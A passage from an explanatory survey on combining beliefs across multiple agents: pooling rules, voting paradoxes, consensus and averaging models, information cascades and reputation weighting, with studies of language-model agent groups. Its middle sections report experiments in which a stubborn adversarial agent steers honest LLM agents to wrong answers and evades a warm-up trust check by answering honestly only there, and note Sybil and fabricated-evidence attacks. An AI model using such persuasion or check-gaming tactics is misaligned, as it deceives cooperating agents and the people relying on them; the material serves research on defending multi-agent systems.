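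The linear average also depends on whether new evidence arrives before or after the agents combine their beliefs. Suppose two agents put the probability that a battery is faulty at 20% and 80%, and then a laboratory publishes a test result that is four times more likely if the battery is faulty. If the group averages first, it gets 50% and then updates to 80%. If the agents update first, they move to 50% and 94%, and the average is 72%. The logarithmic average is 80% in either order. Dietrich and List warn that somebody could exploit a rule that depends on the order by choosing when to release information. In a peer-to-peer group, timing can distort the result even if nobody intends it, because messages reach different agents at different times.

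A linear average can also link two events that every agent considers independent. Suppose one agent gives a 20% chance of a cell defect and a 20% chance of a bad charger, another gives 80% for each, and both treat the two problems as independent. The first agent's chance of both together is 4% and the second's is 64%, so the average is 34%. But the average for each problem alone is 50%, which would imply a 25% chance of both if they were independent. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) proves that the logarithmic average preserves independence in cases like this one. Dietrich and List add that none of the three rules preserves every kind of independence, and that merely accidental independence may not be worth preserving.

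Unless it simply adopts one agent's opinion, no formula can always give the same result both when the alternatives are divided differently and when news arrives after pooling instead of before. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes this conflict and reports a reply by Lindley and by Genest and Zidek, who argued that a pooled probability is nobody's actual belief and so need not behave like one. Their argument is reasonable if the pooled probability only summarises the group's opinions, but less so if each agent adopts it and then updates it.

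Rules that multiply odds are also sensitive to extreme reports. If three agents report 70% and a fourth reports 0.1%, the linear average is 53%, the logarithmic average is 25%, and Bayesian pooling from a 50% prior gives 1.3%. If one agent reports exactly 0%, the logarithmic and Bayesian rules both give 0%, whatever the other agents report. An agent with decisive evidence should have that influence, but in an open network any agent can report 0% without such evidence.

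### Why forecasters push averages away from 50%

People who pool forecasts often don't know how much the sources overlap. They commonly average the forecasts and push the result towards 0% or 100%, which statisticians call extremising. One version multiplies the average log-odds by a factor d. With three reports of 70% and a 50% prior, d = 1 gives 70%, d = 2 gives 84% and d = 3 gives 93%. These are the probabilities you would get from one, two and three independent sources, so choosing d amounts to guessing how much separate evidence the group has.

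Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two reasons for the adjustment in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. The first is that probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors near the ends of the scale mostly pull the average towards the middle. An agent that ought to report 98% can err by only two points upwards but by many points downwards. This does not affect the median or, arguably, the average of the log-odds. The second is that forecasters who each know only part of the evidence sensibly stay cautious, and their average stays cautious even when the group as a whole knows enough to be confident. Satopää and Ungar (2015) similarly say that a weighted average does not behave as if it collected the forecasters' information. Satopää et al. (2014) mention a study by Mellers and colleagues in which extremising improved averaged forecasts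 of international events.

However, pushing forecasts away from 50% can give a badly wrong answer if the prior was not 50%. Suppose three agents each start with a 20% probability of a fault and, after seeing independent evidence, report 30%. Extremising their average with d = 3 gives 7%, even though every agent found evidence of a fault. Bayesian pooling gives 56%. Satopää and Ungar therefore push forecasts away from the marginal mean, which is roughly what one would predict without any specific evidence.

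If the agents share most of their evidence, or overstate their confidence, extremising makes the group's forecast worse. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when a group should instead move the average towards the middle. This matters for language models, which tend to be overconfident when they state their confidence in words. A group can estimate d if it can check its forecasts against outcomes, but it has to guess d when it faces one unusual battery.

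### When majorities contradict each other

Agents often have to give a verdict instead of a probability, and then they usually vote. If the verdict on one question depends on the verdicts on others, majority voting can produce a set of conclusions that no sensible agent would hold. In the bicycle case, suppose the agents agree that the battery is a fire risk if, and only if, the March cells are defective and such a defect can start a fire. The manufacturer's agent abstains and the other three vote as follows.

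| Agent | The March cells are defective | Such a defect can start a fire | The battery is a fire risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair firm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insurer | Yes | No | No |
| Shops | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. Two of three judges may find that a contract was valid, and two may find that the defendant broke it, while only one finds both and holds the defendant liable. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a starker example, in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority accepts each of three premises: the danger is serious, the device would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. Yet all three employees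 vote against buying the device, because each rejects a different premise.

List and Pettit prove that replacing majority voting with another procedure does not solve the problem. They consider procedures that accept any combination of consistent individual judgments, give every member equal influence, and treat every claim in the same way. No such procedure can guarantee that the group answers every question, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from its own conclusions. A group therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements, and List and Pettit set out the options.

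A group can vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, in which case the agents above declare the battery a fire risk. If they vote only on the conclusion, they declare it safe. Voting on the premises makes the group's reasoning clear, but someone has to choose which claims are premises, and whoever does so may decide the outcome. An engineer might start with claims about the cells and use them to predict fires, while an insurer might be surer about the fires and use them to draw conclusions about the cells.

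Another option is to give one member authority to resolve contradictions, perhaps with a right of appeal. List and Pettit compare this with a company's directors. This works, but it restores central control, at least for the cases that matter most.

The group can also require more than a simple majority. With k linked claims, a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k of the votes rules out contradictions, provided each agent is consistent. In the table k is 3, so a claim needs more than two thirds of the votes. To contradict itself, the group would need more than two thirds to accept each premise and more than two thirds to reject the conclusion. Fewer than one third would then dissent on each point, so at least one agent would have to hold all three positions and contradict itself. But with three agents, "more than two thirds" means all of them, and the group above would conclude nothing. The threshold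 gets closer to unanimity as the number of linked claims grows.

Discussion may remove the problem without any change to the rule. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that majority voting gives consistent answers if the agents can be ordered in a line so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. With an odd number of agents, the majority's answers are then those of the middle agent, which are consistent by assumption. The agents in the table cannot be ordered this way. Discussion might change their beliefs so that they can, although List and Pettit do not promise this.

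Probabilities can avoid the contradiction. If the agents in the table are certain of their answers, the linear averages are 67% for each premise and 33% for the conclusion, which is consistent. But the contradiction returns if someone has to act on these averages and treats everything above 50% as true. Dietrich and List have also worked out a premise-based version of pooling for probabilities. In the example, though, pooling the premises separately and multiplying them as if they were independent would give 44% for the conclusion instead of 33%. Agents that share only their averages for the premises lose the information that they disagree about which premise holds.

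### What probabilities leave out

Every rule so far combines numbers, but sometimes the numbers do not contain the answer. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe a customer who has ordered a product with one of two equally common types of connector. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Neither can tell whether the two types match, so both correctly report a 50% chance that they do. Each agent would report 50% whichever type it had seen, so no formula can recover the answer from the two reports. If the agents told each other the connector types instead, they would know whether the order was correct.

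This is consistent with Dietrich's result that sharing probabilities can be enough. The agents' evidence is private and the two connector types are independent, but they become dependent given whether the connectors match. If they do match, knowing one type reveals the other. The serial numbers and production dates in the bicycle case have the same structure, because each is informative only when compared with the other.

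Chu and Shen use the term "reporting loss" for the information about the outcome that the agents' reported probabilities leave out. They measure it using log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, in units called nats. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, and one who said 50% scores 0.693. The reporting loss is the lowest expected score achievable from the agents' probabilities minus the lowest achievable from all their evidence. Both calculations include any information that everybody shares and assume that every agent reports the correct probability. For the connectors, the reporting loss is 0.693, the largest possible value for a yes-or-no question. It is 0 when the agents' evidence is independent in Dietrich's sense.

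### A test with language models

Chu and Shen tested these ideas on two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and on a small Google model, Gemma-4-E4B. In each test, all the agents ran on the same model. They either reported probabilities, which a formula combined, or sent facts to a final reader, another copy of the model. The two Qwen models did the main tasks with messages limited to 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens. The results below are for the 64-token limit unless stated otherwise.

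In the monitoring task, three agents each had a private sensor reading that was right 70% of the time, and all three saw the same inspection of a machine. Their evidence met the independence condition, so probabilities should have been enough, and for both Qwen models, corrected Bayesian pooling did give the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings. Multiplying the odds without the correction counts the shared inspection more than once. When that inspection was right 75% of the time, this raised the expected loss from 0.398 to 0.638, which is not much better than always saying 50%. When the inspection carried no information, both methods had an expected loss of 0.482, because there was nothing to double count.

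The compatibility task extended the connector example. One agent saw an order and the other saw the product, which had to match the connector type and meet capacity and temperature requirements. Chu and Shen tested 60 combinations. Corrected pooling of the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers with each of the three models, while sending the specifications to the reader gave 60. The two Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so better forecasting would not have closed the gap.

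The pooled probabilities were right 44 times out of 60, or 73%, which is only slightly better than an agent that always answered "incompatible". That agent would be right 72% of the time, because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible. The pooled probabilities did contain some information, since their log loss of 0.479 was better than the roughly 0.59 from always stating the base rate, but it was rarely enough to change a verdict.

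Chu and Shen then tested whether the reporting loss predicts how much a group loses by sharing probabilities. Two agents each saw a noisy sensor reading and one digit of a two-digit binary code. Whether the digits matched was a further clue, but neither digit was informative alone. Across nine settings, they varied the reliability of the sensors and of this clue, placed no limit on message length, and measured the gap between corrected pooling and a reader that had all the facts. With the larger Qwen model, the gap was always within 0.020 nats of the prediction. Three of the settings were equally difficult for an ideal reader with all the facts but had predicted losses of 0.074, 0.306 and 0.393 nats. The measured gaps were 0.069, 0.325 and 0.393 nats, so they tracked the missing information and not the difficulty of the question.

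The smaller Qwen model's results fitted the prediction much less well. When given all the facts, it produced 19 invalid answers in 288 cases. Chu and Shen had fixed a heavy penalty for invalid answers in advance, and with that penalty included, pooled probabilities scored better than full facts in six of the nine settings. Facts are more useful than probabilities only if the recipient can use the facts.

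Agents that share facts must choose which facts to send. In the lookup task, one agent knew a machine's error code and another held a manual that said, for each of 16 or 64 codes, whether the machine needed service. With 64 codes, a manual holder that speaks first must in principle send all 64 yes-or-no entries, but if it hears the code first, six bits are enough for the question and one for the answer. With messages limited to 64 tokens, both Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly when the agent with the code spoke first. They answered 74 correctly when the manual holder, without knowing the code, sent as many entries as would fit.

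This advantage disappeared when everyone already knew the code, when the limit was high enough for the whole manual, and when the sender packed the manual into a compact code. For the larger Qwen model, asking first used about 12,200 tokens per question, compared with 4,700 for the single message, because it took three model calls instead of one. Asking first did not help Gemma, which got 35 of 50 answers right with asking and 37 without. In 32 of the 50 exchanges, the agent with the error code failed to pass it on.

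Very compact messages also caused difficulties. With a 256-token limit, the larger Qwen model answered 22 of 25 questions correctly when given a complete 1,024-entry manual in packed form. It answered all 25 when the experimenters let it reason for longer.

Letting the agents talk in turn gave mixed results. In the compatibility task, the two Qwen models got only 50 and 53 of the 60 answers right after a discussion, but both got all 60 right when each agent chose its facts separately. Chu and Shen traced every error to a missing fact. The likely cause was the way the token limit was divided, since the first speaker had only 21 tokens and was advised to send at most two facts, although three were relevant. The result is therefore evidence against tight message limits more than against discussion.

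The tasks were simpler than the bicycle case. The agents knew how the experimenters had generated each case, so they could all work out the correct prior. Facts came as numbered items that a relay copied exactly, so no agent could misquote or invent one. No agent had a reason to hide anything, and most of the irrelevant details, such as the colour of a folder, were easy to recognise. An insurer's agent with thousands of claims files has no list of numbered facts and may not realise that serial numbers matter. In hidden-profile experiments, which are closer to that situation, groups of agents often fail to bring out the decisive facts. Chu and Shen leave open how far their findings apply to such cases.

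Their design was also centralised, since a formula or a final reader combined the contributions into one answer. The experiments therefore show what messages must contain, but not whether agents would reach the answer among themselves. Without that reader, each agent would have to collect the facts itself, often from agents that had received them from others.

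## Theory: how beliefs spread when no one is in charge

Without a final reader, the agents can still tell each other what they believe and keep revising until nobody changes their mind. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that two agents must assign the same probability to a claim if they start from the same prior, update by Bayes' theorem, and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities. Common knowledge means that each agent knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The agents need not have the same evidence or share it. If the repair firm's agent still says 80% after hearing the insurer's 70%, that suggests it has evidence of its own.

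In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that agents who take turns stating their probabilities will agree after finitely many turns, if each agent's evidence can take only finitely many forms.

To adapt a textbook example to the battery, suppose it was equally likely to come from any of nine weeks, and only weeks 3 and 4 produced faulty batteries. The manufacturer's agent can tell whether it came from weeks 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The shops' agent can tell whether it came from weeks 1–4, 5–8 or 9, and each knows what the other can tell. The battery came from week 1, so the manufacturer's agent puts the chance of a fault at 33% and the shops' agent says 50%. When the manufacturer's agent then repeats 33%, the shops' agent can rule out week 4 and moves to 33% too. If the battery had come from week 4, the manufacturer's agent would have started with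 weeks 4–6, used the shops' agent's 50% to narrow them to week 4, and now said 100%.

In this case the agents end up with the belief that all their evidence supports. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that this doesn't always happen. The two agents in the connector example both say 50% from the start, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although their combined evidence would settle the question. Aumann's theorem therefore doesn't show that the belief agents agree on is accurate.

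Its conditions are also hard for AI agents to meet. Models from different vendors are trained on different data, so they have different priors. They also follow Bayes' theorem only roughly, and no agent can be sure that another is honest. The shops' agent could draw its conclusion from a repeated number only because it knew exactly how the other agent reasoned.

### Repeated averaging

Morris DeGroot (1974) studied a much simpler rule in *Reaching a Consensus*. In each round, every agent replaces its belief with a weighted average of all the agents' beliefs from the previous round, including its own. In symbols, b(t+1) = W b(t), where b(t) is the list of beliefs in round t and each row of the matrix W contains one agent's weights, which add up to 1.

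Suppose the manufacturer's, repair firm's and insurer's agents start at 30%, 80% and 70%. The weights are invented.

| Agent | Weight on manufacturer, repair firm, insurer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 30% | 48% | 51.6% | 52.5% |
| Repair firm | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 80% | 58% | 53.6% | 52.5% |
| Insurer | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 70% | 56% | 53.2% | 52.5% |

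In round 1, for example, the repair firm's agent calculates 0.4 × 30% + 0.4 × 80% + 0.2 × 70% = 58%. The limit is an average of the starting beliefs, weighted by each agent's share of influence. An agent's share is the sum of all the agents' shares, its own included, each multiplied by the weight that its holder gives the agent. Here the manufacturer's agent has a share of one half and the others have a quarter each, so the limit is 0.5 × 30% + 0.25 × 80% + 0.25 × 70% = 52.5%. A plain average would have been 60%. The manufacturer's share resulted from three separate decisions about whom to trust, without anyone deciding that it should be half.

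Repeated averaging is linear pooling with weights that nobody chose for the group as a whole. Its limit can never lie outside the range of the starting beliefs, so three agents that each report 70% based on independent evidence stay at 70% however long they talk. Bayesian pooling from a 50% prior would make them more confident.

In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson worked out when averaging leads a large group to the truth. They assume that each agent starts with an estimate equal to the truth plus an independent error that averages zero. As the group grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the most influential agent's share of influence shrinks towards zero.

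Size alone does not ensure this. Suppose every agent gives half its weight to itself and half to one popular agent, which keeps half for itself and spreads the rest evenly among the others. The popular agent's share is one half whether the group has ten members or a million. The group's effective number, meaning how many independent sources it is worth, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. This is about 2.7 for the three agents in the table, and it stays below 4 for the group with the popular agent, however large that group is. A group that has removed its hub can therefore end up with a new one because many agents trust the same member.

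### An agent that never changes its mind

Suppose the manufacturer's agent ignores the others and repeats 30% in every round, while the other two keep the weights in the table. Their estimates fall from 80% and 70% to 58% and 56%, then to about 46% each, and after ten rounds both are within half a point of 30%. Lower trust only delays this. If the other two gave the manufacturer's agent 1% of their weight instead of 40%, they would take about 70 rounds to move halfway to 30%, but they would still end there. The outcome is the same whether the stubborn agent is right, wrong, dishonest or relying on an old report.

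In *Social Influence and Opinions*, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen (1990) changed the averaging model so that, in each round, an agent gives a fixed part of its weight to its own starting belief and the rest to the group's current beliefs. If the repair firm's and insurer's agents each give half their weight to their starting beliefs, they settle at 65% and 59% instead of 30%.

The anchor preserves their evidence, but the group no longer agrees, so it still needs a pooling rule to produce one answer. An anchor also prevents an agent that started out wrong from fully correcting itself. If the insurer's agent learns that all six fires had another cause, it should drop its starting belief entirely, but the formula does not allow this. Anchoring the agent to evidence it can recheck would be safer than anchoring it to a number.

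*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) applied this model to language-model agents. Abedini describes the danger in a press release from her institute, the German security research centre CISPA (*When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem*, published by the science news service idw, 2026). When AI agents from different providers work together, one provider might configure its agent to push the group towards a particular decision. This requires no hacking, because the agent argues for its position through the normal channels.

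In the team's version, an agent can hold on to its starting belief, its latest belief, or both. Holding on to the starting belief limits how far a takeover can go, while holding on to the latest belief can only slow it, because that belief has already moved. Telling an agent to keep returning to its own evidence therefore protects it better than telling it to change its mind slowly, although the two work well together.

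Abedini and colleagues also derive the share of the group's final average belief that comes from a single attacker that never changes its own belief. For an attacker at the hub of a group of N agents, the share is 1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N, where ψ is the weight honest agents ultimately give to others' beliefs instead of their own starting beliefs. The table takes ψ as one half and assumes that agents weigh everyone they hear equally. The last column instead shows how often honest agents in the team's experiments went from a right answer to a wrong one.

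| Attacker's position | Share of final belief, six agents | Share in a very large group | Measured attack success, six agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 58% | 50% | 65% |
| Peer-to-peer group | 31% | 0% | 33% |
| Outer member that talks only to the hub | 23% | 0% | 24% |

The columns are close partly because of the choice of ψ, so only the order really tests the theory. The zeros for large groups hold only if no attacker has a fixed share of everyone's attention. An attacker that does, for instance by writing more persuasively, keeps a lasting share of influence at any group size, and Golub and Jackson's condition fails.

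In the experiments, groups of four, six or eight agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and reported a probability for each option. One agent, the attacker, had instructions to defend a wrong answer. The team used six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, with 100 questions on common sense and 100 on choosing software tools. They counted only questions that all the honest agents ended up answering correctly without the attacker.

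The agents argued in ordinary language rather than calculating averages, and the researchers fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen formula to their reported beliefs afterwards. It accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the type of question. When fitted only to the rounds up to the seventh, it accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. This is a good fit for such a simple formula, but two features of the design help it. Beliefs usually settle within ten rounds, so the last rounds are the easiest to predict. The prompts also told agents how agreeable and how persuasive to be, and these traits are close to the quantities in the formula.

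The team concludes that groups with a hub have a smaller safety margin than decentralised ones. This is true if the attacker can corrupt the hub, because the honest agents then hear only from the attacker. But an honest hub gave slightly better protection than a peer-to-peer group against an attacker who was an ordinary member. If the attacker were equally likely to be any of the six agents, it would succeed about 31% of the time in the group with a hub and 33% in the peer-to-peer group. The argument against a hub therefore depends on how much easier it is to corrupt the hub than an ordinary member.

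The most effective defence in the study also needed a central owner, who knew the right answers to some questions, scored each agent's first answers, and told the other agents how far to trust that agent. With GPT-5 mini, ten warm-up questions reduced attack success from 19% to 2%. But when the attacker knew which questions were the warm-up and answered them honestly, success rose to 83%, far worse than with no defence. Continuing to check a random fifth of the later questions brought it down to 35%. The four companies in the bicycle case have no such owner, and nobody can score their agents' answers about faulty batteries until someone has opened some of the batteries.

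### What an agent gets to read

Averaging models assume that an agent takes in everything it receives. But a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and the software around it often decides which messages it sees. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the messages an agent could read from those that influence it.

In their model, each source's score is the agent's exposure to that source multiplied by the source's standing in the whole network. The model raises each score to the power 1/β, where β is called the attention width, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1, their influence is 50%, 30% and 20%. With β = 10, it is nearly equal, at 35%, 33% and 32%. With β = 0.1, the first source has over 99% of the influence.

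Suppose a group keeps averaging, and one source has the highest score for every other agent. Liu and colleagues prove that if attention is narrow enough, the group's effective number is at most 8, however many members it has. As β approaches zero, the effective number approaches 2. The limit is 2 rather than 1 because the dominant agent attends to another agent, which then shares its influence.

When attention is wide and links run both ways, the effective number approaches (Σdᵢ)² / Σdᵢ², where dᵢ is the number of agents that agent i hears. This equals the size of the group only if every agent hears the same number of others. In a group of 24 where one agent hears the other 23 and each of them hears only that agent, the effective number is about 3.8, even if every agent reads everything it receives.

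The team tested the idea with 24 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. The copies worked on hidden profiles, which are tasks whose right answer appears only when the members combine their private evidence. The agent at the centre always gave a fixed wrong answer. Groups with narrow attention were right about 9% of the time, and groups with wide attention about 73%. The accuracy of narrow-attention groups did not collapse when the central agent was no longer wrong, and a Llama model showed the same pattern.

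In one task, a team has to flee a chemical spill, and everybody knows that the evacuation plan lists Maple Lodge as safe. One agent knows that the only road there has washed out, another that the chemical cloud is drifting towards Pine Retreat, and another that Cedar Station has a working radio. A fourth agent has no private information. With narrow attention, it read only the message about the cloud and chose Maple Lodge. With wide attention, it read all three messages and chose Cedar Station.

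However, β is a setting in the experimenters' software, not a property of the model. The software ranked the messages by influence, showed the agent enough of them to cover 90% of their total influence, and withheld the rest. With narrow attention, the agents usually didn't see the facts they needed. The experiment is good evidence that whoever filters an agent's messages can decide what a group concludes, but much weaker evidence about whether language models pay too little attention to what they do read.

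The link between the theorem and the real agents is also weaker than it first appears. A separate theorem limits how far real agents can depart from the averaging formula, but only if they stay anchored to their starting beliefs, which they did not do in the hidden-profile runs. In runs with anchoring, the limit held in all 254 cases, but this was mathematically guaranteed because the team calculates the limit from the deviations it measured in the same run. It is more informative that the formula's predictions accounted for 74% of the variation in the groups' real estimates.

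Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no hub. Each source has a "price" that rises when it receives more than its share of attention, and a higher price reduces its influence on every reader. If prices adjust fully, every source has equal influence and the effective number equals the size of the group. With one adjustment per round, accuracy in the narrow-attention hidden-profile runs rose from 10% to 61%. In an open network, though, giving every source equal influence helps a Sybil attacker, because fifty false identities would receive fifty equal shares.

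### Copying earlier verdicts

On an open network, agents often arrive one at a time, read the earlier verdicts and add their own. Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch modelled this in 1992. In the standard version, each agent has a private signal that is right two times in three. The agent sees all earlier verdicts but not the signals behind them, gives the verdict that is more likely to be right, and flips a coin if both are equally likely.

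The first agent follows its own signal. The second agent gives the same verdict as the first if its own signal agrees, and otherwise flips a coin. The first two verdicts are both right with probability 5/9, both wrong with probability 2/9, and split with probability 2/9. After a split, the two verdicts cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

After two identical verdicts, the third agent ignores its own signal. Suppose both verdicts are "faulty". The first gives odds of 2 to 1 that the battery is faulty. The second multiplies those odds by only 1.25, to 2.5 to 1, because the second agent may have flipped a coin. A private signal of "sound" would halve the odds to 1.25 to 1, which still favors "faulty", so the third agent says "faulty" whatever its signal. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing from the third's verdict and ignores its own signal too. This is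 an information cascade, in which agents copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence.

The cascade is wrong with probability (2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%. An agent that followed only its own signal would be wrong 33% of the time, so a long line of agents is hardly better than one. If 15 agents instead gave their verdicts without seeing each other's, the majority would be wrong only about 9% of the time. Both groups have the same quality of evidence, but in the cascade nearly all of it stays private. A thousand more agents would make the cascade look more convincing but no more accurate.

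In the trading study by Krafft and colleagues, copying could work because each new decision added a little fresh evidence, but once a cascade starts, new decisions add none. However, a cascade is easy to break because it rests on odds of only 2.5 to 1. An agent whose evidence is right three times in four has odds of 3 to 1, so it will contradict the cascade if its evidence points the other way.

Agents can avoid cascades by recording their own verdict before they read anyone else's, or by sharing probabilities instead of verdicts. If the first agent reports 67%, the second reports 80% when its signal agrees and 50% when it does not, so the third can work out both signals. This works only if the agents reason as the model assumes. Liu and colleagues note that earlier studies found language models siding with the most confident agent even when the evidence favoured a minority.

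### When fewer links help

If early errors spread through communication, less communication might make a group more reliable. Kevin Zollman (2007) found this effect in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. In his simulations, agents choose between an established method and a new one, without knowing that the new one is slightly better. In each round, every agent uses the method it thinks is better and shares the results with its neighbours.

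A run of bad luck can make the better method look worse. Suppose repair shops are choosing between an old test that finds 50% of defective cells and a new one that finds 55%. In ten trials on defective cells, the new test finds fewer than five about 26% of the time. If every shop sees the same unlucky results, they may all go back to the old test, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. If each shop hears only from two neighbours, the unlucky results spread slowly and some shops keep using the new test. Zollman's sparsely connected groups took longer to settle on a method but more often chose the better one.

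Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) tried a wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* They found that sparser communication helped only where learning was hard, with few agents, few trials per round and a small difference between the methods. Elsewhere, it mainly slowed groups down. The effect is therefore a poor general argument for restricting communication.

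*The Benefits of Interaction Constraints in Distributed Autonomous Systems* (Crosscombe and Lawry, 2023) reports a similar benefit in a different task. In its simulations, 20 drones with unreliable sensors explored 126 locations. When two drones disagreed about a location, both became uncertain and looked for more evidence. A drone stopped looking once it was certain about every location. The group made far fewer errors when only some pairs of drones could exchange beliefs than when any two could, probably because wrong readings spread less widely before another drone had checked the location itself.

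In both models, group members collect evidence as they go and stop once they are convinced. In the bicycle case, most of the evidence is already in the companies' files, so fewer links would mainly keep the companies from matching serial numbers with production dates. The models would apply if the repair firm stopped photographing connectors because the group had declared the battery sound.

### When a group can match a centre

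Averaging and cascades both lose evidence because agents pass on conclusions. In Xu's "mesh inference", agents pass on observations instead, so the group can do as well as a central system as long as the relevant observations can reach the agents that need them. Each observation keeps a label naming its original source.

Suppose one agent knows that batteries from two production runs caused ten fires in total, and another knows that the first run caused four more than the second. Neither agent alone can tell how many fires the first run caused. They can work out that it was seven by combining what they know, but not by averaging their beliefs.

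An agent that links two others may have to pass on information it has no use for. Xu tested a chain of three agents in which only the first had a fact that the third needed. The third agent learned nothing if the middle agent learned the fact without passing it on, but recovered the fact exactly if the middle agent did pass it on. In a larger simulation, 20 agents each saw only part of a problem with six unknowns. Their average error was 0.041, the same as a central solver's, compared with 0.805 for agents that worked alone. If the connection breaks, an agent falls back on its prior, so its answer is less complete but not pulled towards a false one.

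The labels prevent double counting because an agent that receives the same observation by two routes can see that both copies came from one source. But agents must keep the original label each time they forward an observation. When Xu let each agent relabel what it forwarded as its own, the number of messages in a ring of agents doubled every round, because the same observation kept returning as if it were new.

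The proof assumes linear views, bell-curve errors, and that all agents follow the rules for accepting and forwarding observations. The simulations used invented data that met these conditions and did not involve language models. A language model may leave out a crucial detail, as Gemma often did with the error code in Chu and Shen's lookup task, or rewrite another agent's finding without saying where it came from.

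The labels also identify a source but don't show whether it is honest. Xu points out that an agent could report observations its own data do not support, or withhold those that would help a rival, and leaves open how to give agents a reason to report honestly. If the manufacturer's agent invented a successful test of the March cells, the other three would receive the result with a correct label, count it once, and reach the same wrong answer as a centre that accepted it.

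## Reputation: how sources are weighted and how the weights are gamed

If the manufacturer's agent had invented a test result before, the other agents would have good reason to discount this one. A source's reputation weight is the influence it has because of its record or what others say about it. Agents can earn weight by being right, by collecting good ratings, or by giving answers that fit what other agents report, but an attacker can imitate all three, at least for a while.

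### Weight for being right

The simplest method gives all sources the same weight at first. When the outcome of a question becomes known, the group multiplies each source's weight by e^(−η × loss). The loss measures the source's error on a scale from 0 to 1, as the squared error in the Brier score does, and a larger η cuts weights more sharply. The group then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them in a linear average for the next question.

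Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi prove a guarantee for this rule in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006). With N sources, T questions and η = √(8 ln N / T), the group's average loss exceeds that of the best source by at most √(ln N / (2T)). For 10 sources and 1,000 questions, η is about 0.136 and the excess is at most about 0.034. Nobody needs to know in advance which source is best, and the guarantee holds even if an opponent picks the outcomes.

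With this η, a single answer changes the weights only slightly. If the battery turns out to be faulty, the manufacturer's agent, whose estimate was 30%, has a loss of 0.49, and the repair firm's agent, whose estimate was 80%, has a loss of 0.04. The repair firm's agent then has 1.06 times the weight of the manufacturer's. After 50 questions with the same gap, it would have about 21 times the weight.

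If reports and outcomes are public, every agent can calculate the weights itself, so the rule needs no hub. But enough outcomes must be known. With four sources and ten resolved questions, the limit is 0.26, which is more than the 0.25 an agent scores by always answering 50%. The best source is also a poor standard if all the sources share a mistake, so some rules weight sources by their independence rather than their accuracy.

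### Weight from other agents' ratings

Agents that cannot wait for outcomes can rate each other from experience. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes an influential way to combine such ratings, developed to reduce downloads of fake files in anonymous file-sharing networks.

In EigenTrust, each agent counts its good experiences with another agent, subtracts the bad ones, and treats negative totals as zero. It then divides its trust among the others in proportion to these scores. Suppose the insurer's agent has sent the repair firm's agent eight useful reports and two useless ones, for a score of 6. The manufacturer's agent has sent it three useful reports and one useless one, for a score of 2. The repair firm's agent gives 75% of its trust to the insurer's agent and 25% to the manufacturer's.

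Ratings from trusted agents count for more. At each step, the new trust in agent j is (1 − a) × Σ tᵢcᵢⱼ + a × pⱼ, where tᵢ is the current trust in agent i and cᵢⱼ is the share of its trust that agent i gives to agent j. A fraction a of the total trust goes to agents the designers trust from the start, and pⱼ is agent j's share of that fraction. In the table, a is 0.15 and the repair firm's agent is the only one trusted from the start.

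| | Manufacturer | Repair firm | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's agent gives | – | 50% | 50% |
| Repair firm's agent gives | 25% | – | 75% |
| Insurer's agent gives | 20% | 80% | – |
| Trust at the start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Trust after one step | 12.8% | 51.8% | 35.4% |
| Trust in the end | 16.2% | 46.9% | 36.8% |

The repair firm's figure after one step is 0.85 × (⅓ × 50% + ⅓ × 80%) + 15% = 51.8%. Without the pre-trusted share, the calculation is the same as the one for shares of influence in repeated averaging.

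The pre-trusted members protect the group against false identities. Suppose fifty false agents join and rate only each other, and none of the three companies trusts them. In each step, they keep 85% of their trust among themselves and receive none from outside, so their total shrinks towards zero. If the group had spread the 15% evenly over all 53 members, the false agents would end up with 50/53 of all trust, or about 94%. The pre-trusted members therefore act as a small centre, and so does whoever chooses them. If a pre-trusted member turns dishonest, it can pass its trust on to others.

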